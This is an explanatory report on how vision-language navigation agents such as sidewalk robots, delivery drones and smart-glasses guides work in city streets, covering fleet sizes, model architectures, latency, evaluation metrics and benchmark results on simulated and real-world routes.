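# Navigation agents in city streets: the safety and reliability of sidewalk robots, drones and augmented-reality guides

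## What are urban navigation agents, and where are they used?

An urban navigation agent is a system that perceives a street and repeatedly chooses movements, or directions for a person, to reach a goal. In 2026, these agents come in three forms. Sidewalk robots are small ground vehicles, mostly for delivery, that travel on sidewalks and crosswalks. Delivery drones fly meals and parcels over the same neighborhoods. AI guides are assistants on smart glasses or phones that tell or show pedestrians where to go or what lies ahead.

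Researchers call the underlying problem embodied navigation. For most of its history, they wrote separate programs for tasks such as finding an object, reaching a coordinate, and following a written route. The newer approach starts from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Because developers train VLMs on very large collections of images and text, a VLM may recognize a construction fence or read a "sidewalk closed" sign without specific programming for either. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that developers have trained further to output movements or waypoints, which are the points the robot should head for next.

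*Foundation Models for Embodied Navigation* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveys this newer work. It includes only systems in which a pretrained model forms the core of decision-making, and excludes those in which a VLM merely captions images or detects objects. This distinction is also useful for judging systems on the street, because a company can truthfully advertise "foundation models" (large models pretrained on broad data, including VLMs) while older software still picks the path and works the brakes.

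### One turn of the loop

Suppose a delivery robot is at a street corner and needs to reach a café across the street. Its camera takes an image, which the agent compares with the goal and with images from the last few seconds to choose the next move, such as waiting at a red signal. The robot carries out that move, and the camera takes a new image, which depends partly on what the robot just did. The agent then repeats the process.

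Gao and colleagues express this as a policy, π(*a_t* | *o_≤t*, *g*), which assigns a probability to each possible action *a_t* at step *t*, given the goal *g* and everything the agent has observed up to then, *o_≤t*. The agent selects its action according to this policy. In the simplest kind of VLA, the trained model is the policy. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025), a survey of attacks and defenses, gives nearly the same account but adds the agent's earlier commands to the inputs and includes a stop command that ends the run. The agent therefore has to decide when to stop, and it fails if it goes past the right door, even if it drove well.

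*Introducing Robostral Navigate*, from the French developer Mistral AI, describes a recent VLA that illustrates the "decide" step. The model has 8 billion parameters and receives ordinary color images from one camera, along with a plain instruction, such as to leave a lobby, follow a corridor and stop at a particular shelf. It outputs the spot in the current image where the robot should go next and the direction the robot should face on arrival. If the next spot lies outside the image, the model gives distances and angles instead, such as two meters forward, one and a half meters to the left and a turn of 25 degrees. A controller still has to convert this output into the motion of wheels, legs or rotors.

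All of this takes time, and the street can change in the meantime. The delay between an observation and the action or advice based on it is called latency. The American sidewalk-robot company Serve Robotics reports in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it filed with the securities regulator, that its newest robots can reach 11 miles per hour, or about 4.9 meters per second. At that speed, a robot with a latency of half a second travels almost two and a half meters before it acts on what it observed.

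An ordinary map application on a phone falls outside the definition because it does not perceive its surroundings. It uses the user's position and a stored street network, so it would miss scaffolding put up that morning, which an AI guide with a camera might detect.

### Three forms, and how many of each

The three forms differ in what the agent controls. A sidewalk robot moves itself and can stop in most kinds of trouble. Serve fits its robots with a mechanical brake that stops them if power, electronics or computing fail. Being stopped is the robot's safe state, the condition a system should fall back to when it cannot continue safely, though a robot stopped in the middle of a crosswalk may not be safe. A drone also moves itself, but it has to keep flying until it finds somewhere to land. An AI guide gives advice, and a person decides whether to follow it. This adds a check on the agent's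 errors only if the person can see or otherwise detect them.

Sidewalk robots have the best public numbers. In April 2026, the Estonian-founded company Starship Technologies reported a fleet of more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations in eight countries (*Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream*, 2026). It also reported 10 million deliveries since its founding, 22 million kilometers traveled and roughly 200 million road crossings. These totals average about 2.2 kilometers and 20 crossings per delivery. According to the timeline on its website, the company made 2.5 million of those deliveries in 2025.

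Starship's robots now make more than 125,000 crossings a day. At that rate, a mishap that occurs once in a million crossings would happen about every eight days.

Serve, which spun out of Uber in 2021, ended 2025 with over 2,000 sidewalk robots. When it announced its annual results, Serve Robotics (2026) said they were in 20 cities across six metropolitan areas. For the second quarter of 2026, Serve Robotics (2026) reported an average of 792 robots performing deliveries, including the indoor hospital robots it acquired in January. So fewer than two in five of the robots it has deployed were making deliveries on an average day, and the outdoor share must be lower. Dividing incidents by fleet size therefore understates the incident rate of active robots. Serve also cut its revenue forecast for the year, citing lower delivery volume than expected through Uber Eats.

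The available figure for Coco, a competitor in Los Angeles, Chicago, Miami and Helsinki, is older and less certain. *Coco Claims Largest Urban Fleet*, a note from the market-research firm Sacra, repeats Coco's own statement that it had around 1,000 vehicles in August 2025.

The best-known delivery drones belong to Amazon's Prime Air, Zipline, and Wing, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet. According to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*, delivery firms are expanding ahead of Part 108, a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board investigate the crash of a Prime Air drone in Michigan. This section does not establish how many aircraft each company operates or how many flights it makes, and the sidewalk figures cannot be used to estimate those numbers.

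AI guides are hard to count for a different reason, because the devices they run on have other uses. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market data from Counterpoint Research showing that worldwide shipments of smart glasses without displays rose by 210 percent from 2023 to 2024, and that shipments in each half of 2025 were more than double those in the same half of 2024. It also cites an International Data Corporation forecast that yearly shipments of displayless glasses will roughly double between 2026 and 2030, while those of see-through glasses, which lay digital information over the wearer's view, will about quadruple. These figures include glasses used only for music and photographs, and leave out phones, which can act as guides without new hardware. Judging by the figures, spoken directions could spread before visual ones, such as an arrow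 drawn on the pavement, which need a display.

### What the deployed machines run on

Serve has published the most detail. According to its annual report, its AI models identify sidewalk surfaces, intersections, doorways, elevators, traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, and predict where moving things will go next. The robots carry cameras, ultrasonic sensors and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. *How Serve Robotics Achieved 99.8% Success for Last-Mile Autonomous Delivery*, an undated case study by NVIDIA, which supplies Serve's onboard computers, also lists high-definition maps. This is the familiar design of a self-driving vehicle, in which many specialized models each perform a narrow task and other software uses their outputs to plan a path. The business section of the annual report names no vision-language model.

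Serve Robotics is moving toward "end‑to‑end learned autonomy", in which a single trained model goes from sensor data to movement. The company gave faster adoption of this approach as a reason for buying the start-up Vayu Robotics in August 2025 (Serve Robotics, 2025). NVIDIA describes Serve as integrating foundation models with its existing autonomy software, which could mean anything from using a large model to label training data overnight to having one steer the robot. Serve's report and NVIDIA's case study do not specify which tasks such a model performs on the street today, or on how many robots, so they do not establish whether Serve's fleet is VLM-driven or uses a VLM at all.

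Starship's April announcement describes a learning loop in which data from each crossing improves perception, navigation and safety, but it does not identify the type of model that learns. The press release has too little detail to show whether Starship uses a vision-language model (VLM). Sacra's note on Coco mentions teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely, but this does not show which models run onboard. It is also unclear whether Prime Air, Wing or Zipline use VLMs in flying their aircraft, and the use of vision-language-action models (VLAs) in research drones does not answer that question.

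VLMs fit most naturally in AI guides, whose only output is words or symbols about a scene. The smart-glasses survey credits foundation models with widening what glasses can interpret from the wearer's point of view. This finding is about the field, and it does not establish which model generates a particular product's walking directions, or whether those directions come from the camera rather than from a conventional map service with a voice.

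Operators have engineering reasons to go slowly. Lisondra, Benhabib and Nejat (2025) reviewed the use of foundation models in robots for homes, hospitals and service work in *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots*. They found that the models strain a robot's limited computing power and energy, while constant reliance on remote servers is often impractical because of delay, unstable connections and privacy. They also found that current methods estimate their own uncertainty poorly, so a robot may proceed with confidence on incomplete sensor data. Both problems seem at least as serious on a sidewalk as in a hospital corridor.

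Mistral's model, by contrast, was designed as a VLA from the start. Mistral reports that it runs on wheeled, legged and flying robots, but in its announcement the company names no sidewalk or drone fleet that uses it. For now, the fleets with the most street experience have the least documented use of VLMs. Evidence about those fleets does not automatically apply to the models with the most documented VLM designs, which have little public street experience, or vice versa.

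### Operating domain and scores

Every claim about an agent's performance holds for some set of conditions. An agent's operating domain is the places, weather, light and traffic in which it is meant to work. Engineers of automated vehicles call this the operational or operating design domain. Serve's definition includes roadway types, speed range and environmental conditions. Its claim of "Level 4" autonomy depends on that definition, because Level 4 means that a robot can drive for periods inside its domain, but not necessarily outside it, without a human overseeing its movement.

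In June, Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would wind down its operations on American university campuses and move more than 1,200 robots, around two-fifths of its fleet, to grocery delivery in Europe and the United States. Its chief executive, Ahti Heinla, described the early campus work as taking place in "closed, controlled environments" and argues that it prepared the company for open city streets. It may have, but the company's total of 10 million deliveries combines trips along campus footpaths with trips across four-lane roads, which are different evidence of reliability.

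Researchers usually evaluate agents in tests rather than in real use. In a closed-loop test, each action changes what the agent sees next, as in the loop above. Researchers can instead show a model a recorded image and ask what it would do. This takes less work, but it hides how errors build up. An agent that drifts half a meter to the left sees a slightly unfamiliar view, which makes the next error more likely, and after ten steps it may face a wall that isn't in any recording.

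The basic score of a closed-loop test is the success rate, the share of runs in which the agent reaches its goal, whatever happens on the way. Reaching the goal normally means stopping within a set distance of it. A second score, success weighted by path length (SPL), also takes account of detours:

SPL = (1/*N*) × Σ *S_i* × *ℓ_i* / max(*p_i*, *ℓ_i*)

*N* is the number of runs. For run *i*, *S_i* is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, *ℓ_i* is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and *p_i* is the length of the path the agent took. Take two runs, each with a shortest path of 100 meters:

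- Run 1: the agent arrives after 125 meters and scores 1 × 100/125 = 0.8.
- Run 2: the agent never arrives and scores 0.

The success rate is 50 percent and the SPL is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4.

On city streets, SPL can score an unsafe route above a safe one. If the extra 25 meters in the first run took the agent to a marked crossing, another agent that reached the goal by cutting straight through traffic would still score a perfect 1.0. Test designers can fix this by computing the shortest path over legal routes only. The success rate has a similar flaw, because a robot that bumps into a pedestrian and then reaches the café still counts as successful. The safe success rate counts only runs that reach the goal with no collision, hazard contact or traffic violation.

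A success percentage means little without these details, as two published figures show. NVIDIA reports that Serve's robots completed 99.8 percent of more than 100,000 deliveries, which implies about 200 failures per 100,000. The robots work on mapped streets, and remote supervisors can help them at intersections or when they get stuck. A delivery can count as complete even if it needed an intervention, in which a human takes over from the agent or corrects it, and the rate doesn't show how many deliveries needed one. Mistral reports a success rate of 76.6 percent for its model, implying a failure on nearly one route in four. That figure comes from R2R-CE, a simulated indoor benchmark in which an agent follows written instructions, without human help, through buildings that were absent from its training.

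## How does a vision-language agent turn a street view into movement?

A customer might hand a sidewalk robot a parcel and ask it to "take this to the pharmacy entrance across the road". The robot has to work out which pharmacy the customer means, choose a route, estimate its own position, recognize the crosswalk, pick the next stretch of ground and turn its wheels. An error at any of these steps carries over to the later ones, which often cannot detect it.

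The systems described below are research prototypes, so their faults are not evidence about the commercial robots now making deliveries.

### From the request to the wheels

*WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with wheeled legs that handles every step from a named destination to movement. Google's place search turns the name into a location, and its route service returns a walking route. The system then replans the route on OpenStreetMap's pedestrian network, so that it follows sidewalks and mapped crossings, and splits it into directions such as "Turn left onto the crosswalk and cross the road". Errors can occur before the robot moves. The search may return the wrong branch of a pharmacy chain, the map may lack a crossing, and the map pin may mark the middle of a building instead of the door the customer asked for.

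The robot also needs to estimate its own position. Satellite positioning in cities is commonly off by several meters, enough to put the robot on the wrong side of the street. Many earlier agents follow the route as a series of satellite coordinates, so a five-meter error can shift the path five meters, perhaps into traffic. Patel and colleagues use the satellite position only to decide which direction applies next, and leave the exact path to the camera. On one run through Zurich, the position estimate drifted up to 12.7 meters from the route as the robot neared a crosswalk, but the robot still crossed on the stripes. With this design, position errors become errors in the timing of maneuvers, and most of the system's failures in simulation happened when it ordered a maneuver too early, too late or at the wrong junction.

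The model receives a reduced version of the camera image. *UrbanVLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) passes each image through two vision encoders, shrinks the result and converts it into tokens, the units in which a language model also receives words. Small objects can be lost when the image is reduced. One of the models in WayTrace receives images at most 640 pixels wide. At that width, a 20-centimeter signal lamp on the far side of a 15-meter road would be about three pixels across in the view from the simulated robot's 105-degree camera.

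The model then has to match words to places in the image, which researchers call grounding. *DA-Nav* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from map instructions such as "turn right in 50 meters", which suit a pedestrian but are too coarse to steer a robot. It lays a grid of 11 rows and 29 columns over the part of the image that shows the ground ahead, and its VLM selects six cells that mark the robot's path over the next three seconds. It uses a grid because VLMs seem better at locating things in a picture than at estimating coordinates in meters. A grounding error can produce a smooth path to the wrong place, such as a driveway beside the crosswalk.

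Software still has to convert the chosen spot into a distance. Both DA-Nav and WayTrace use measured depth where they can, and otherwise assume that the ground is flat. On flat ground, a camera at height *h* sees a point at distance *d* at an angle *θ* below the horizon, so that:

*d* = *h* / tan *θ*

With the camera half a meter up, a point 5 degrees below the horizon is 5.7 meters away. If a loose paving slab tips the robot forward by one degree, the same point appears at 4 degrees, and the formula puts it more than 7 meters away.

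Finally, a controller turns the target into motion. DA-Nav's controller slows down for sharp turns and steers toward the farthest of the six points, because following the nearer ones would carry small fluctuations in the model's output into the movement. But aiming at the far end of a curved path tends to cut the corner, where there may be a curb or a stroller. An AI guide follows much the same steps, but a person carries out the movement.

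### One action at a time

In the simplest design, a general-purpose VLM chooses from a list of actions. In *UrbanGround*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed such models in a simulated Hong Kong that they built from the government's 3D map data. On each turn the model receives a street-level view or an overhead map and returns one structured action. It can move or sprint in one of four directions for a set time, look around, jump, use the map, or end the run. The map marks the agent's position but shows no route, so the model has to find one.

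This design needs no navigation training, and the log records every choice. But the model has to handle everything, including small corrections that people make without thinking. If it outputs a command to walk for three seconds, it gets no new view until the walk ends. Ju and colleagues found that agents often repeated the same action after something blocked them, even when they had identified the right overall direction.

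Their simulator also pauses while the model computes, unlike a real street. *RT-Safe* (2026) describes a test in which pedestrians and vehicles keep moving and signals keep changing during that interval, so a pedestrian can walk into an agent that is still waiting for its next action.

### A whole trajectory

Li and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) to output a path directly. Twice a second, their system takes in images from four cameras on a robot dog. It also receives the next 40 meters of the map route, written out as points two meters apart, and the distance and direction of the next turn. The language model produces an action token, which a small neural network decodes into waypoints, each with a position and a heading. An off-the-shelf local planner then carries out the path.

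Because one model receives both the route and the view, it can adjust the path when the two conflict. For example, if the mapped route crosses a flower bed, the model can bend the path back onto the sidewalk. This also makes its errors harder to trace. When the robot heads the wrong way, the waypoints don't show whether the model misread the scene or followed a bad route. In the street tests, the model ran on a remote server, and a safety operator watched the robot and stopped it whenever it behaved unsafely.

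### Slow commands and fast steering

WayTrace divides the work among three models that run at different speeds. The top model, which Patel and colleagues call the orchestrator, is an off-the-shelf VLM on a remote server. Every two seconds it receives the nearby directions, a satellite image 50 meters wide, camera images from the last 15 meters of travel and the current command. It keeps that command or issues a new one, such as "Cross the road". A second VLM, on board the robot, draws the command as a trace, a line of ten points in the camera image. The third model, a small policy, follows the trace and updates the robot's motion five times a second. The researchers trained this policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward.

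The system can be written as three functions:

- *c_t* = *O*(*x_(t−1.3)*): the orchestrator *O* chooses the command *c_t* from inputs that are about 1.3 seconds old.
- *τ_t* = *f*(*x_(t−1.5)*, *c_t*): the onboard VLM *f* draws the trace *τ_t* from the command and from images that are about 1.5 seconds old.
- *a_t* = *π*(*D_t*, *q_t*, *v_t*): the fast policy *π* sets the motion *a_t* from the latest depth image *D_t*, a goal point *q_t* 4.5 meters ahead along the trace, and the robot's velocity *v_t*.

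A new command therefore takes effect about three seconds after the camera took the image it is based on. At walking pace, the robot covers about three meters in that time, following its previous path and steering around obstacles.

To reach the pharmacy, the robot would need three commands at the road: one to enter the crosswalk from the correct side, one to cross, and one to leave the crosswalk and make the next turn. For each command, the onboard vision-language model first chooses a goal point and then draws a path to it, because a model that draws the path directly tends not to settle on one branch of a junction. The model also receives five past images. In simulated runs that involved a turn, the robot turned again after completing it in 56 percent of runs without these images, compared with 9 percent with them.

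Because the commands are written, researchers can find which step failed. Patel and colleagues replayed 957 of the orchestrator's decisions and judged that 5.1 percent contained an error that would end the mission. They found no such errors in the 200 cases where the robot should have kept its current command, but found them in 9 of the 87 decisions about leaving a crosswalk. If each of ten decisions had an independent 5 percent chance of a mission-ending error, the robot would get through all ten about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). This estimate is too pessimistic for plain sidewalk because the replayed decisions overrepresent turns and crossings. Still, Patel and colleagues expect a high failure rate on routes of several kilometers with dozens of maneuvers.

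### What walking images, simulators and human drivers teach

Robot data are slow and expensive to collect, so none of these systems learned mainly by driving around cities. Images recorded by people walking are a cheaper substitute. Patel and colleagues drew on 51,907 crowd-sourced image sequences from 182 cities and regions. For each usable sequence, they reconstructed the camera's movement, projected the walker's later path into the earlier images, and had a vision-language model write the command that would have produced that path.

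Such data show only the path the walker took, so a model can learn to predict the usual path through a scene and ignore the command. To counter this, the researchers added 863,000 samples, many of which pair the same image with different commands, such as taking the left or right fork.

The data also don't show people waiting, because the researchers removed sequences in which the walker paused and the points in a trace have no timestamps. The onboard VLM can therefore learn from this data where people cross a road, but not when to cross.

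Simulators can provide examples of collisions without hurting anyone, and they record exactly where everything was. But their routes are more accurate than those a navigation app gives. Li and colleagues trained one version of their model on exact routes and another on routes with random errors added. In simulation, the version trained on exact routes did slightly better, succeeding 93 percent of the time against 89 percent. The researchers then tested both on a real curved sidewalk 60 meters long, where the navigation app's line was about 10 meters off. The version trained on exact routes completed an average of 42 percent of the route over ten trials, mostly because it kept heading for the misplaced points. The version trained with errors completed all of it. This was one sidewalk and few trials, but the gap is large and reverses the ranking from simulation.

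Human driving adds the mess of a real city, in small amounts. Li and colleagues combined about 40 hours of simulated driving with roughly 8 hours in which people steered a robot remotely through Beijing. They deliberately included places where the navigation app was wrong, and a little bad driving so that the model would meet penalties. They scored each action as follows:

reward = 0.5 × progress − 1 × collision − 1 × deviation

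Progress is the newly completed part of the route. Of the other two terms, one equals 1 if the robot collides and the other equals 1 if it strays too far from the route. Otherwise, each equals 0. The formula has no term for traffic signals, so a robot that crosses on red, stays on its route and hits nothing loses no reward. The model can learn to obey signals only from the examples it imitates.

Recordings of good drivers also contain few examples of recovery, because good drivers rarely stray far from their path. Yuan and colleagues created such examples in a driving simulator. They pushed the steering off course until the vehicle was at least 35 centimeters from its path, then recorded the return. They discarded the frames in which the vehicle was drifting away, so that the model would not learn to drift. Of about 286,000 training samples, 128,000 show recovery.

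### How drones differ

A ground robot has a position on a plane and a heading, while a drone has three coordinates of position and three of rotation. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same landmark can look drastically different as altitude and angle change. A pharmacy's sign may be obvious from the sidewalk but invisible from above, where the building's roof looks like those around it.

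Drones also have a flight controller, separate software that keeps the aircraft stable and tracks waypoints. The navigation model only has to choose where to go. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldVLN*, reduce each choice to four numbers:

*a_t* = (Δ*x*, Δ*y*, Δ*z*, Δ*ψ*)

The first three are movements in space and the last is a change of heading. Their system works as a VLA but is built around a video-generation model instead of a VLM. It predicts in compressed form how the view will change over the next short stretch of flight, and decodes this prediction into waypoints. After the drone has flown them, the system replaces the predicted views with the real ones before predicting again. Without this correction, the model can keep basing new predictions on views it imagined. A version that predicted the whole sequence at once lost track of the landmarks it was meant to follow.

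Zhao and colleagues trained the model entirely in simulation and then flew it on a small quadrotor without further training. The model ran on a remote server and sent waypoints to the drone. They tested it indoors in a 10-by-15-meter arena with 14 motion-capture cameras and outdoors in an open area with GPS, both of which are easier settings than a street between tall buildings.

Cai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AirNav*, chose the menu approach for their drone model, AirVLN-R1, which they made by training a VLM on aerial routes and instructions. The menu is short:

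- fly 5 meters forward
- turn 30 degrees left
- turn 30 degrees right
- stop

The model can output up to eight of these actions before it receives another image, so the drone may fly 40 meters on a single decision. Because the drone turns in steps of 30 degrees, its heading can be up to 15 degrees off, which would put it about 10 meters to one side after 40 meters. The researchers give 20 meters from the target as an example of a success threshold, so a flight to the pharmacy could count as successful even if it ended over the wrong side of the road. The drone kept a fixed altitude in the real flights, so they did not test whether it can descend to a door.

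Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* that a menu of actions simplifies decisions but can produce clumsy paths, while continuous control allows finer movement but makes long routes harder to plan. They also count limited onboard hardware among the main obstacles to real-world use. In AirVLN-R1, for example, the drone sent its images to a laptop, which forwarded them to a remote server, and the model took about 0.85 seconds per step on a powerful graphics card.

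This arrangement depends on a working connection. WayTrace also relies on a server, and its robot holds its position after 20 seconds without a valid command. A drone that loses contact with its server has to hover or land. Cai and colleagues advise using their model only with safeguards such as human intervention and geofencing, which keeps an aircraft inside a set boundary.

### What collision avoidance can correct

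WayTrace's onboard VLM sometimes draws its line straight through a parked bicycle. Patel and colleagues accept this because lower layers of the system handle obstacles. Software keeps only the part of the line that lies on visible, walkable ground and ends it half a meter before an obstacle. The fast policy then steers around whatever appears in the depth image. This works even when the VLM has missed the bicycle completely, because the depth image still captures the bicycle's shape.

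The fast policy receives depth, a goal point and the robot's velocity, so it cannot detect a misread signal, a wrong junction or the wrong pharmacy. A red signal, for example, has the same shape as a green one. Each of these errors gives the policy an ordinary goal point across clear ground, and it will steer the robot there smoothly. Catching them requires a separate check on what the scene means, such as the traffic-signal recognition that Serve lists among its robots' functions.

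A tram has a shape, but it may arrive too fast for the robot to react. A new command takes three seconds to take effect, and in that time a tram moving at 30 kilometers per hour covers 25 meters. Patel and colleagues state that their system can't yet stop for red lights or approaching trams because of its latency. At one tram crossing in Zurich, the operator paused the robot to check that nothing was coming.

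The researchers also ran a comparison that separates the two kinds of error. Two earlier navigation models, CityWalker and VAMOS, often stalled at obstacles in the simulated city. When the researchers gave both models WayTrace's fast policy, their robots rarely stalled or fell, and success rates rose from 20 to 37 percent for CityWalker and from 13 to 63 percent for VAMOS. But crossings outside the marked crosswalk also rose, from 21 to 55 percent for CityWalker and from 13 to 32 percent for VAMOS. Part of this increase may come from the waypoints, because the original versions followed a route the researchers had checked, while the modified ones followed the web map's line. Even so, better obstacle avoidance helped the robots get farther but did not keep them on the crosswalk.

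WayTrace made the same kind of mistake on a real street. On a run to a Starbucks in Zurich, the orchestrator issued a crossing command several meters too early, so the robot started crossing beside the stripes and reached them only partway across. Open road is not an obstacle, so it did not trigger the avoidance layer.

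## How well do current models find their way through a city?

General-purpose VLMs can usually identify a shop across the street, and the better ones can steer a simulated pedestrian to a place already in view. They almost never reach a destination several streets away. Models trained specifically for navigation do better, but they have little track record outside simulation.

### UrbanGround's copy of Hong Kong

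The broadest recent test is UrbanGround, a simulated Hong Kong in which Ju and colleagues evaluated twelve models from 2025 and 2026 on 810 tasks. Hong Kong is hard to navigate because its terrain is steep and its walkways keep switching between street level and footbridges, so heading straight for a destination can lead to a spot with no way in.

Human testers completed every task under the same limit as the models, which was 150 turns of up to two seconds of movement each, or five minutes of walking in total. This shows that the tasks are possible, but it isn't a human success rate to compare with the models' scores, because the researchers corrected problem tasks before including them.

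On most routes, an agent succeeds if it ends within 15 meters of the destination. Scores fall steeply once the goal is out of sight:

| Task | Number of tasks | Lowest of 12 models | Highest of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize something nearby | 80 | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Judge a direction | 60 | 23.3% | 58.3% |
| Explore briefly to answer a question | 80 | 46.3% | 82.5% |
| Short route, goal in view | 80 | 15.0% | 81.3% |
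| Follow written turn-by-turn directions | 50 | 6.0% | 42.0% |
| Find a type of place, such as a park | 60 | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Work out the destination from a need | 60 | 3.3% | 15.0% |
| Avoid closures announced at the start | 30 | 0% | 6.7% |
| Long route | 80 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Visit several places in any order | 60 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Keep a series of timed appointments | 60 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Replan after a closure on the way | 30 | 0% | 3.3% |
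| Long route among moving pedestrians | 80 | 0% | 3.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had the best score on both short and long routes, reaching 65 of the 80 nearby goals and 4 of the 80 distant ones. Six of the twelve models reached no distant goals.

How well a model described a street was a poor predictor of how well it moved through one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 79 percent of the questions about its surroundings, more than any other model, but reached 49 percent of the nearby goals. The older Claude Opus 4.6 answered 71 percent correctly and reached 75 percent of the nearby goals.

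Part of the trouble is that models judge direction poorly. On questions such as whether a landmark lay ahead, behind, to the left or to the right, the best models were correct 58 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four options. An agent that loses track of which way it has turned will have trouble matching a map to the view in front of it.

More than half of the long runs ended closer to the goal than they began. Ju and colleagues examined GPT-5.5, which reached no distant goal. On 54 of the 80 routes, it cut the distance to the goal by at least 20 percent at some point, but it kept that gain to the end on only 27. On average, it finished with 99 percent of the original distance still to go. Ending each run at its closest point would have lowered that average to 67 percent, but the model still would not have reached any of the goals.

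Two of these runs show the difference between a good recovery and a bad one. In the first, when a hedge blocked its way, GPT-5.5 found the ramp to a footbridge and crossed a complicated interchange properly. In the second, it cut across the road toward the goal, ran into an obstacle in the middle and kept trying to walk forward, which would leave a real robot stuck in traffic.

### Moving people and closed roads

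When Ju and colleagues added moving pedestrians to long routes, the agents collided with someone in 76 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the model. The instructions never told the agents to avoid people. The agents also got no new view during a movement, although two people walking toward each other at an ordinary pace close a gap of more than five meters in two seconds. UrbanGround's agents lacked the fast obstacle-avoidance layer that a robot such as WayTrace has for this situation. The collision rates therefore describe a general-purpose model in sole control of every step, and don't estimate how often a delivery robot would hit someone.

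In another respect, the test is too easy. Its simulation, unlike the one in *RT-Safe*, pauses while the model computes, so a slow model is not penalized.

The road-closure results are harder to excuse because the instructions were explicit. Partway through each of 30 runs, a notice told the agent that a stretch of path had closed. The closure also appeared on the map, and the agent had been told that crossing it would fail the task. Claude Opus 5 did best, respecting the closure in 14 runs (46.7 percent), while the lowest-scoring model did so in 3. Even these figures may overstate compliance, since an agent that never got near the closed stretch would presumably count as respecting it.

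In the closure runs, every model spent at least 93 percent of its time on mapped pedestrian paths. But an agent that keeps to the sidewalk has not necessarily registered a change of plan, because it may be walking along a sidewalk that workers have just closed.

Poor light had a less consistent effect. Every model's accuracy in answering questions was about 4 to 15 percentage points lower at dusk than in clear daylight. On short routes the effect varied, and GPT-5.5 did as well at night as by day.

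UrbanGround covers one city, and its agents kept a written history of earlier turns but not the earlier images. Newer models, or the same models with a better memory and a separate steering system, could score higher.

### Older models in Tokyo and beyond

Two tests built from real street imagery also found low scores, but with earlier generations of models. In *360CityArena*, Watanabe, Miyai and colleagues (2026) reconstructed Tokyo's Akihabara district from 360-degree videos of 85 streets and tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 175 tasks. Gemini had the highest average score, 17.1 percent. Five students averaged 77.3 percent, but they already knew the area, which makes them a tougher comparison than strangers.

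The gap between people and models was widest when the task was to reach a goal marked on a map. People succeeded 92 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached one of 25 goals and the other five models reached none, although the easiest routes averaged only 124 meters and about three decision points.

An agent can get stuck even when nothing blocks its path. In one failed search, GPT-5 was looking for a restaurant called Jonathan's and guessed that it was above a takeout shop. It spent about 30 turns looking up and down at the same building, glanced to the right, and went back to looking up and down until it ran out of turns. When the researchers gave it a photo of the restaurant instead of the name, it walked past the shop and found the right corner. GPT-5 found 48 percent of the 25 landmarks from photos and 16 percent from descriptions. Delivery robots might similarly benefit from a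 picture of the customer's door.

Agents in this test can move only along the recorded paths and can't bump into anything, so the scores contain no information about collisions.

*CitySeeker* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested still older models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL. The models received requests such as "Please find the nearest restroom" or a remark about being thirsty, and moved between street-view panoramas 20 meters apart. The best of the 27 models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, ended within 50 meters of the target on 21.1 percent of routes, compared with 13.9 percent when directions were chosen at random.

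Ten people searched the same panoramas with the same 35-step limit and succeeded only 30.1 percent of the time. A model could match humans on this test and still fail about seven times in ten. "Human level" means something quite different here than in Akihabara, where the participants knew the streets.

Wang and colleagues also found that scores fell when they gave two models a live map showing the model's position, heading and full planned route. Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 21.1 to 7.6 percent and GPT-4o from 18.3 to 11.7 percent, even though both followed the planned route more closely than before. In their reasoning, the models sometimes wrote that they should turn left according to the map, then chose the view straight ahead. They also wrote that they were near the destination when they were still at the start.

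That second mistake may explain why the paths seemed to improve, since the path-matching score can look good when an agent hardly moves. Without a map, the model with the best path-matching score took about five steps per route and reached only 6.9 percent of its targets.

Weaker evidence of the same problem comes from Akihabara. GPT-5 solved 8 of 25 problems about how landmarks relate to each other when it had a map showing its location, and 12 when Watanabe and colleagues took the map away. Most other scores barely changed, and the difference of four problems could be chance.

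Navigation agents can still use maps. UrbanVLA receives its map route as a list of points and WayTrace receives written directions, and both have followed such routes on real streets. The trouble in CitySeeker came from giving a general-purpose model a picture of a map and having it match the picture to the street.

### How errors compound

The earlier estimate for ten WayTrace decisions is one case of a general formula. If a route takes *n* independent decisions, each right with probability *p*, and a single uncorrected error ruins the trip, then:

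probability of success = *pⁿ*

An agent that makes each decision correctly with probability *p* = 0.98 has a 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36 chance of completing a 50-decision trip, so it fails on nearly two trips in three.

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors. The chance that a decision leaves an unrepaired error falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and success over 50 decisions rises to 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90. The advantage of repair grows with the length of the trip:

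| Decisions | No errors repaired | Nine in ten errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 150 | 5% | 74% |

This is why repeated blocked moves do so much damage. An agent that walks into a railing loses a few turns if it backs up and looks for a gap, but if it keeps repeating the forward command, that ordinary mistake makes the whole run fail. Lost progress is similar, because an agent that doesn't notice it is moving away from the goal has no reason to turn around.

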